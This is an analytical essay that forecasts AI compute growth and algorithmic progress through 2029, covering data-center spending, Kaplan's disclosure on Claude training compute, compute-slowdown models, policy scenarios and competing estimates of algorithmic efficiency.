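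Converting spending into computing power requires an estimate of the price of an operation. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If spending rises 106% in a year, as TrendForce expects for 2026, while purchased computing power grows 2.5-fold, each dollar buys roughly 20% more than the year before. This is a crude estimate, because the spending also covers buildings and ordinary cloud servers. If each dollar again buys 20% more in 2027, a 60% rise in spending would buy about 1.9 times as much new computing power as in 2026, which is slower growth than the recent 2.5-fold a year.

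New chips add to those already running. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That rate cannot last if sales grow only 2.5-fold a year, because growth in the total gradually falls to the growth rate of annual additions. If capacity grows 3.3-fold in 2026, 70% of it will be less than a year old at the end of that year. If annual additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach 18 times its 2026 level by the end of 2029, rather than the 36 times that continued 3.3-fold growth would produce. If annual additions stay at their 2026 level, the total will still triple. These figures ignore retired chips, which matter little over three years because servers last longer than that. Google, for example, expects its servers to last six years.

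A working data center needs money, chips, electricity and a finished building, and the scarcest of these limits total compute. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could replace buildings and power as the main bottleneck in 2027–28. A forecaster should estimate each limit separately and take the lowest, but doing this with central estimates gives too high an answer. Suppose chips, power and buildings would each allow either 30 or 50 gigawatts, with equal probability and independently of one another. The total is 50 only if all three allow 50, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise it is 30. The expected total is therefore 32.5 gigawatts, although each limit averages 40.

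### What companies have already committed

Most of the capacity that will open in 2027 is under construction. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count 60 gigawatts being built and just under $1 trillion in non-cancelable data center leases signed in 2026. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, including energy and inventory as well as computing equipment. It had another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

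Companies have committed to only part of the computing capacity they may add in 2028 and 2029. Meta, for example, will start paying rent on a Texas site in 2028 and on a Louisiana site in 2029. But a fast project that opens in December 2029 can start as late as autumn 2028, so nobody has to decide on it now. A company can also finish a building and postpone filling it with chips, which make up most of the cost.

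Even firm commitments can slip. In October, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh also warns that new ways of financing data centers hide some obligations and depend on a few tenants. Those tenants could default even on leases they cannot cancel.

Satellite tracking also covers a limited part of the total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the more than 60 large sites in Epoch AI's July 2026 count have the computing power of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents, and those outside the count are in places that are harder to watch.

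### How a company divides its compute

A laboratory uses its chips for research experiments, reinforcement learning, final training runs and serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of what a company might disclose: 64% of its compute goes to making models more capable, 21% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle.

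The 64% for research and development includes experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning, so the final training of a released model gets only a small part of it. An Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that this part is about a tenth. In Dean and Larsen's example, that would be about 6% of the company's total compute. Raising that share to 12% would double the compute for final training without extra spending.

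The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips matters more than the total supply. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 25,000 H100s produce about 8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A frontier-scale run of this size uses less than a thousandth of the world's AI chips for three months. The largest runs could therefore keep growing fivefold a year, the rate Bengio and colleagues estimate, even if total capacity grows much more slowly. Over three years, they would grow 125-fold while capacity grew 18-fold, so the largest run's share would have to rise sevenfold. If the share stayed the same, the largest run would grow about 2.6-fold a year.

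Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates compute and expects the figures to shift if laboratories agree to slow down. A forecaster should therefore give the allocation its own uncertainty rather than assume it stays constant.

### What Kaplan's disclosure does to past trends

Laboratories usually keep training compute secret, so the published trends depend on outsiders' estimates. Kaplan disclosed that outsiders had typically guessed too high for Claude and that most of the 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations, which calls those trends into question. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some of the models were well below that figure, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, but that compute was still essential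 to research. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

The effect on a fitted trend depends on whether the overestimates grew over time. If outsiders always guessed twice the true figure, the line is too high but its slope is right. But if they were right about the models of 2023 and four times too high for those of 2026, an apparent 125-fold increase (fivefold a year) would really be 31-fold (3.1-fold a year). Extending the wrong slope to 2029 would multiply the error by four again, making that year's forecast sixteen times too high.

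The disclosure doesn't show that this happened to the trend for the largest runs, because it covers only one company, whose largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be among the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the discussion that backslashN started, had estimated that the smaller Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations on about 50,000 H100s. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic used about half that hardware, and thinks it used 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, which halves the number of operations an H100 can perform in the same time. Together these changes lower the estimate to roughly 8 × 10^25. Nesov's guess for the next, larger model is about 1.5 × 10^27.

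A limit of 10^26 is still useful data, but a forecaster who enters it as the value for each Claude model will overestimate again. Statistical methods for censored data, where the analyst knows only that a value lies below some limit, can use the disclosure correctly. Widening the range for other closed models would also be sensible, since outsiders estimated those in much the same way.

### What a compute slowdown would do to capabilities

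Slower growth in compute would mean smaller training runs and fewer research experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that includes both effects. It starts from two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up the search for better algorithms, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

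When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the second equation settles into a steady state in which A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this takes only months at recent growth rates. They then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, so both grow at the same rate. Combining the equations gives

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

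where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. The multiplier is then 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.9. This fits OpenAI's record, in which compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. The value of λ/β also implies that almost half of the harm from a compute slowdown comes through slower research.

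One test of whether γ is constant compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers balanced model size and data. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, which suggests that returns may be diminishing.

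Their forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. As a result, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress they require falls in the slow period. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling adds seven months of delay. Allowing for diminishing returns makes the delays much longer. The one-week horizon at 50% reliability then comes seven years late instead of two.

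Progress has already outpaced these dates. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week, and two more doublings at the recent pace would bring it to a working month by the middle of 2027. The proportional rule also fits recent data less well. Until 2025, compute and the horizon both doubled about every seven months. The horizon has since doubled about every four months, while You finds that chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023. Each doubling of compute now comes with about 1.75 doublings of the horizon. If the additional progress doesn't depend on compute, a slowdown in compute growth would delay capabilities less than the model predicts.

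The model also leaves out research labor, human or artificial, so it doesn't let AI systems that do research speed up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, as halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues state that their approach rules out runaway improvement from software alone. Kaplan's disclosure doesn't contradict the model, because a company can keep its final training runs small and still use huge amounts of compute on experiments.

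### Three scenarios to the end of 2029

The scenarios below combine the growth of installed compute with the proportional rule, using the recent ratio of 1.75. They assume that the leading laboratories keep a constant share of the world's compute. All figures are multiples of the level at the end of 2026.

| Scenario | Installed compute | Compute for improving models | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
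| Investment continues | 10–18× | 10–18× | 55–160× |
| Financing tightens | 4–6× | 4–6× | 12–22× |
| Laboratories cap development | 10–18× | 3–5.5× | 7–19× |

**Investment continues.** At the upper end, chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. At the lower end, spending grows 60% a year, as TrendForce expects for 2027, and each dollar buys 20% more computing power each year. Three years of 60% growth would raise the nine companies' annual spending from $957 billion to about $3.9 trillion, so even the lower end requires a lot from investors. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and says it can pay for its plans. The horizon still grows far less in this scenario than the 512-fold implied by a steady four-month doubling time, because installed compute grows more slowly than it has since 2022.

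**Financing tightens.** In this scenario, spending rises 60% in 2027, because companies have already committed most of it. In 2028 it either levels off or falls by half, and then stays at that level. There are signs of strain. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the capital spending of the five largest American builders will exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they increasingly rely on debt and leases. The free cash flow of the four companies Fitzgerald covers fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion.

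Their spending plans also date from before the autumn sell-off. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, 2026), and Reuters found investors worried about financing and returns (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). OpenAI depends on its revenue to pay for much of the compute it rents. According to Fortune, that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months are too short to establish a trend, but a long pause would be hard to sustain for a company that has planned for fast growth.

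**Governments or laboratories limit development.** The table uses Dean and Larsen's proposal, in which the share of compute spent on making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while customers get 51%. Companies would log every job on their chips, and outside auditors would check the records. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The cap cuts development compute by a factor of 3.3, about as much as a financing crisis would, but leaves plenty of chips for running the models. The table assumes that investment continues despite the cap, which may be too optimistic because Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar forecast explicitly excludes serious efforts to slow AI.

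The limits laboratories have adopted so far are much milder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei (2026) suggests a legislated wait of 60 to 90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but rejects a complete pause.

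Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modeled how much these measures would delay AI that can fully automate AI research. The median delay is about two months for the 60–90 day wait, two weeks for the 14-day wait if it stayed in force throughout, and two or three days for the six-week training delay, because research continues in the meantime. At a four-month doubling time, a two-month delay lowers the horizon on any given date by about 30%, which is far less than the difference between the scenarios in the table. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, comparing it with the few months that separate competing American laboratories.

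Laws could have a bigger effect. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). It has not become law. If it passed and were enforced in 2027, American development compute would fall close to zero, and the table's third row would be far too high for American laboratories. Since 19 November, the United States has also required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). This rule could hold back Chinese models without changing the best American ones, so it should get less weight in a forecast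 for the world's best model than in one for China's best model.

### Conditional forecasts and averages

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 60% to continued investment, 25% to tighter financing and 15% to a development cap, with central estimates of 13-fold, 5-fold and 4-fold compute growth, respectively. The weighted average on a logarithmic scale is about 8.6-fold, which is outside the range of every scenario in the table. Growth is at least tenfold if investment continues and sixfold or less under tighter financing or a cap.

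Separate forecasts for compute with and without deliberate limits also stay useful for longer. If Congress passes a ban, readers can use the forecast for that case. With an averaged forecast, they would first have to separate the two cases. A legislator deciding whether to support a cap needs to know what would happen with and without it, and the forecaster's guess about the vote doesn't help. That guess is also less reliable than the rest of the forecast. Engineers can measure how long a data center takes to build, but nobody has a record of similar votes from which to estimate the chance of a ban. A forecast of very rapid progress may even change the decision by persuading governments to act.

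A pension fund choosing its investments now, or a university planning a course for 2029, can't wait to see which scenario comes true and needs one set of probabilities. Anyone who wants to score the forecast later, or compare the uncertainty from political decisions with the uncertainty from algorithms, needs one too. For these uses, the forecaster has to give each scenario at least a rough probability and should combine whole distributions instead of central values. A simulation can do this by picking a scenario at random according to its probability and then drawing a growth rate from that scenario's range. The result keeps two separate peaks, one for continued investment and one for the other two cases. Anyone who disagrees with the probabilities can change them without changing the rest of the simulation.

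## Separating algorithmic progress from compute

Developers have used more training compute and better algorithms almost every year, so a plot of capability against time shows only the combined effect. How much each contributed matters little to a forecast unless one of their growth rates changes. Suppose effective compute has grown fifteenfold a year. Compute may have grown fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or the other way round. If investors pull back and compute only doubles each year, while algorithms improve as before, effective compute will grow sixfold a year in the first case and tenfold in the second. Over three years, that is 216-fold or 1,000-fold.

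### Why a trend line cannot separate them

In their 2025 paper on the capability index, Ho and colleagues write the relationship as a simple equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b × years

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, and b is the yearly gain from better algorithms when compute stays the same. If compute grows at a steady rate g, its logarithm is g × years plus a constant. Ability then rises by k × g + b each year. The data determine only that sum, so they can't separate k from b, a problem statisticians call collinearity.

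The best models gained 0.55 units a year on this index. If their compute grew fivefold a year (g = 1.61), every row of the following table fits that trend equally well.

| k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms (b) | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.8× |
| 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5× |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 49× |

The last column, e^(b/k), is the factor by which a year of better algorithms reduces the training compute needed to reach the same ability. To choose between the rows, an analyst needs models whose compute was unusual for their date, such as small models from recent years, or experiments that vary either algorithms or compute while holding the other fixed.

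### Fitting performance to compute and date

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sources of test text, Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Their starting point was a scaling law in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training data (D). They then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year:

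loss = A / (N × e^(n × years))^α + B / (D × e^(d × years))^β

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate n + d. In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), so efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3).

The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the form of the equation. Ho and Besiroglu's team tried about 90 versions and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave nearly the same median, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The team also names collinearity as a limitation, because developers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger training runs together. The fitted rate implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but the dataset contains no direct example of a gain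 even half that large.

The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms on any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. If they have worse algorithms, the error goes the other way. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the study's first author, calls this objection potentially devastating. Parker Whitfill, who raised it, argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Ho also reports a wider interval based on updated data, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

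### Subtracting compute growth from the trend

Another approach measures the effect of compute separately and treats the rest of the trend as algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues used it alongside their slowdown forecast. In their model, with all growth rates in natural logarithms per year,

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where γ, as before, is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. Rearranging gives the residual:

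growth of algorithmic efficiency = growth of horizon / γ − growth of compute

For example, if the horizon doubles every seven months, its natural log grows by 0.693 × 12/7 = 1.19 a year. Dividing by a γ of 0.454 gives 2.62, the yearly growth in the log of effective compute needed to produce that trend. If compute grew fourfold a year, it accounts for 1.39 of the 2.62. The remaining 1.23 is algorithmic progress, or about 3.4-fold a year.

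The published estimate is 1.265, with a 95% interval from 0.667 to 3.614. It uses METR's horizons and Epoch AI's compute figures for non-Chinese models.

| | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in natural logarithms | 0.667 | 1.265 | 3.614 |
| Growth per year | 1.9× | 3.5× | 37× |
| Growth over three years | 7× | 44× | 51,000× |
| Orders of magnitude over three years | 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

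Uncertainty about γ can produce almost all of this range. In the example with round numbers, a γ of 0.58 would give a rate near the low end and a γ of 0.24 would give one near the high end. The range extends further upwards than downwards because γ is in the denominator. Whitfill and colleagues measured γ on only two families of models and warn that it may not apply to others.

An error in compute growth has a simpler effect. If compute grew 3.1-fold a year and outsiders thought it grew fivefold, the annual factor for algorithms should be 1.6 times higher. Kaplan's disclosure that Claude models used less compute than outsiders believed therefore supports a larger role for algorithms. Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This correction doesn't change the growth of effective compute, which depends only on the horizon and γ.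 A simulation should therefore not draw the growth rates for compute and algorithms independently, because some runs would combine two high rates and imply faster past progress than anyone observed.

The same calculation gives a much higher residual for recent progress, about 20-fold a year, assuming a four-month doubling time and fivefold compute growth. Part of the increase may come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and γ may differ for models that rely on them.

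Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to the capability index in 2025. They estimated the slope k within three families from Meta, each with four models that shared a training recipe but differed in size. The three slopes averaged 0.168, which implies algorithmic progress of about sixfold a year. LLaMA 2 alone implies fourfold a year and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold, and the intervals together run from no progress to 50-fold. The researchers trust the LLaMA 3.1 slope less but found no strong reason to exclude it.

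Other methods gave different estimates of algorithmic progress on the same index. Estimating k from all model families together gave 2.7-fold a year, but probably put k too high, because the larger models also tended to have better algorithms. Fitting k and b jointly gave 20-fold a year, with an interval from 7 to 40, but this regression is fully subject to the collinearity problem. The choice of method therefore changed the central estimate by a factor of seven, with almost no change in the data.

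### Comparing models that match

An analyst can avoid estimating k by finding models that reached the same ability with different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues sorted models into ability bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they selected the first model and every later one that used less compute than all those before it, then fitted a line to the decline in compute. Across ten overlapping bands, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They also compared models from different dates that used similar amounts of compute, and found a median gain of 0.4 units of ability a year. If k is 0.168, that corresponds to efficiency growing about elevenfold a year.

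Each of these comparisons uses only a handful of models, and a badly chosen pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply more than 200-million-fold progress a year, when in fact the two companies had different methods at the same time.

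MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. One objection is that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. Later models look much more efficient if the first model to reach the same level used more compute than necessary.

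Catching up can also be easier than moving ahead. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation looks like a huge efficiency gain because the small model's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. It helps much less in building a model better than the best available teacher. A rate of progress measured from models that are catching up is therefore probably too high for forecasting the best model in 2029, though it suits a forecast of how soon smaller developers will reach today's level.

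### Retraining models with old components

The most direct way to separate the two causes is to train models with old and new methods and measure how much compute each needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small models. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Moving from the LSTM, an older design, to a modern transformer, the design used in today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings from the individual changes predicts a factor of 21.7, so a list of individual improvements can greatly overstate their combined effect.

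Gundlach and colleagues accounted for much of the gap between a factor of eight and 22,000 by repeating the comparison at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one that required more compute. But most later improvements to the transformer helped about equally at every size tested.

They then extended the measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 352-fold of it. Another 3.7-fold comes from the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers increase data as fast as model size instead of using most new compute for larger models. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

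Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the result depends on extrapolating the curves about five orders of magnitude to the target, and it is sensitive to their slopes. But the direction of the effect is plausible. If the benefit of an algorithm rises with compute, some of the progress that analysts attribute to new ideas comes from using an old idea at a larger scale, and that part would slow if compute growth slowed.

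The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because they are twice as efficient at every size. Fast past growth relative to the LSTM therefore doesn't guarantee any future gain over today's models.

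These experiments don't measure the effect of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did so by training models with a public recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, in many combinations. Loss on different datasets isn't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Together, the newer data and recipes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain is well below the product of the separate gains, here 44-fold.

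Results from such small models may not carry over to the largest ones. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps a small model more, because it has little capacity to spare for poor text. They also note that many changes to the training recipe mainly made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable across thousands of chips. A test at 10^19 operations shows almost none of that benefit.

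### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Method | Period | Growth per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Retraining, small scale | 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 9× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Fit to compute and date | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 20× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Residual from time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 44× |
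| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Residual from index | 2023–2025 | 6× | 216× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Matching | 2023–2025 | 10× | 1,000× |
| MIRI | Matching, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 4,000–216,000× |

The lowest estimates come from experiments that included only some of the improvements. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or reinforcement learning, and Patel and Han tested public datasets but not model-generated data. A residual includes everything that raises capability apart from the training compute an analyst has counted. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for this residual because most of it comes from better data. Patel and Han's result supports that at small scale. Ho and Besiroglu's team could not distinguish better data from algorithms that learn more from the same data, since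 both reduce the amount of data a model needs.

Post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning stage, explains another part of the gap. The 2024 estimate measures loss and excludes post-training. The capability index and the time horizon include its benefits, but developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. If that amount has grown faster than the published figures, part of the residual attributed to better algorithms comes from extra compute.

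Some useful inventions hardly show up in an efficiency ratio. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduced the memory a model needs to handle long texts. At a fixed text length, it performed slightly worse than the original method, so a test like Gundlach and colleagues' would record a loss. But it made much longer inputs practical, and later variants recovered most of the lost performance.

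The scale of the test also matters. Retraining experiments use the smallest budgets and give the lowest estimates of progress, as we would expect if algorithmic gains grow with scale. The higher estimates also cover more recent years, so some of the gap may be real acceleration, but we can't tell how much because the published studies differ in too many other ways.

A forecast of the best models should use a rate that includes data and post-training, as long as the compute projection counts training compute in the same way. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Over three years, this compounds to 1,000-fold growth, with a range from 8 to 125,000, or 0.9 to 5.1 orders of magnitude. Ho presents this estimate as a personal judgement that might change from day to day, but it is still a better starting point than the confidence interval of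 any single study, which leaves out the disagreement between methods. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should also lower this rate, because some past gains depended on scale.

### Spending more on each task

Capability scores also rise with inference compute, which developers usually set high when they report results for reasoning models. The residual formula has no term for this, so it counts the benefit as algorithmic progress. Adding the missing term gives

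growth of horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency) + δ × growth of inference compute per task

where δ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when inference compute per task rises by 1%. Leaving the term out makes the residual too high by δ/γ times the growth of inference compute. As an invented example, take a δ of 0.1 and inference compute that grows tenfold a year, or 2.30 in natural logarithms. The error is then 0.1/0.454 × 2.30 = 0.51. Removing it from the central estimate of 1.265 lowers algorithmic progress from 3.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year.

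The available evidence gives only a rough upper limit on this effect. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The switch to reasoning therefore accompanied 8 of the 14 points, or 57%. Inference compute alone probably accounts for less. Reasoning models also go through far more reinforcement learning, which helps them make better use of the extra steps. Laboratories have also moved their effort away from models without reasoning, which would otherwise have improved faster.

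Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, but each answer cost substantially more. That gain is as much as a year of progress at Epoch AI's central rate. Analysts who measure efficiency over a period that includes the end of 2024 will count it in their growth rate, and extending that rate to 2029 assumes a similar gain every year.

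A one-time rise in spending per task shifts the capability trend upward, but the trend stays steeper only if spending keeps growing. If computation per task grew tenfold every year, it would be 1,000 times greater after three years. Cheaper chips and more efficient models could offset some of the added cost, but many users would not pay the rest. A forecaster can separate the effect of higher spending from other progress by projecting what the best model achieves at a fixed cost per task, then adding another estimate for users willing to spend more.

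### Measurements that would narrow the range

Most of the error in the residual comes from γ, so the most useful thing outsiders can do is measure γ on more families of models. The models in a family need the same training recipe, known compute and a wide range of sizes. Many models with downloadable weights qualify, but Costa's audit showed that hardly any have a published time horizon. Running METR's tasks on a few more families would show whether LLaMA 3.1 is an exception. However, these families are often a year or more behind the best closed models and may not show how much compute matters once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of training.

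Laboratories could answer the question more directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes two calculations with invented numbers. In the first, a laboratory trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so efficiency improved about 3.3-fold. In the second, the laboratory trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 operations. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

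The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 shows how much of the gain depended on the larger budget. Davidson guesses that companies normally make the first calculation and that the difference is small, because they compare algorithms that are only months apart. Gundlach and colleagues found a larger effect because they compared designs across a decade in which budgets grew enormously. Davidson wants companies to publish both figures, which would largely settle how much the gains from their current algorithms depend on budget. If the figures also covered reinforcement learning at a fixed inference budget, they would remove the biggest confounder.

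The pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are a step in this direction, because they cover pretraining alone. But Kaplan and OpenAI plot loss against time, which combines the effects of better algorithms and larger runs. To estimate algorithmic progress in pretraining, outsiders would also need the pretraining compute for each point and a scaling curve for one fixed recipe, so that they know how much of each improvement to attribute to compute. The figures on compute allocation that Anthropic has started to publish are more useful for estimating research effort than for estimating the efficiency it produces.

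Commercial secrecy will limit what laboratories release. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret that evidence. An efficiency ratio would reveal much less than a training recipe, so it may be easier to publish. Repeating Patel and Han's experiment with 100 or 1,000 times as much compute would not require any company's secrets. It would show whether the benefit of better data shrinks in larger models, as they suspect, and whether the benefit of better recipes grows.

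## Allowing for methods nobody has found yet

Past growth rates reflect methods that researchers have already found, but some of the methods behind the best models of 2029 may not exist yet. Forecasters can allow for these by estimating how often new methods have appeared, how much each one improved the models and how long laboratories took to use it, then putting those estimates into a simulation.

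### A worked example

A jump is a gain from a new method that earlier growth rates did not contain. The simplest model treats jumps as a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of exactly n jumps in T years is then

P(n) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^n / n!

Suppose a forecaster lists three jumps for the ten years to December 2026: the transformer, the Chinchilla rule and reasoning models. The rate λ is then 0.3 jumps a year, and the expected number of jumps in a three-year forecast, λT, is 0.9. The chance of no jump by the end of 2029 is 41%, of one 37%, of two 16%, and of three or more 6%.

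Each simulated jump also needs a size. In orders of magnitude, Gundlach and colleagues' figures put the transformer at 2.5 and the Chinchilla rule at 0.6, and the estimate they cite for the first reasoning models is 1.0. If S is the size of a jump, then

expected gain = λT × average of S

variance of the gain = λT × average of S²

The table shows how the answer changes with the list. The last row treats each of two 2026 events, discussed below, as a jump of half an order of magnitude.

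| Jumps on the list | Number in ten years | Chance of at least one by the end of 2029 | Expected gain, in orders of magnitude | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 1 | 26% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The above and Chinchilla | 2 | 45% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The above and the transformer | 3 | 59% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| The above, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's 2026 pretraining gains | 5 | 78% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

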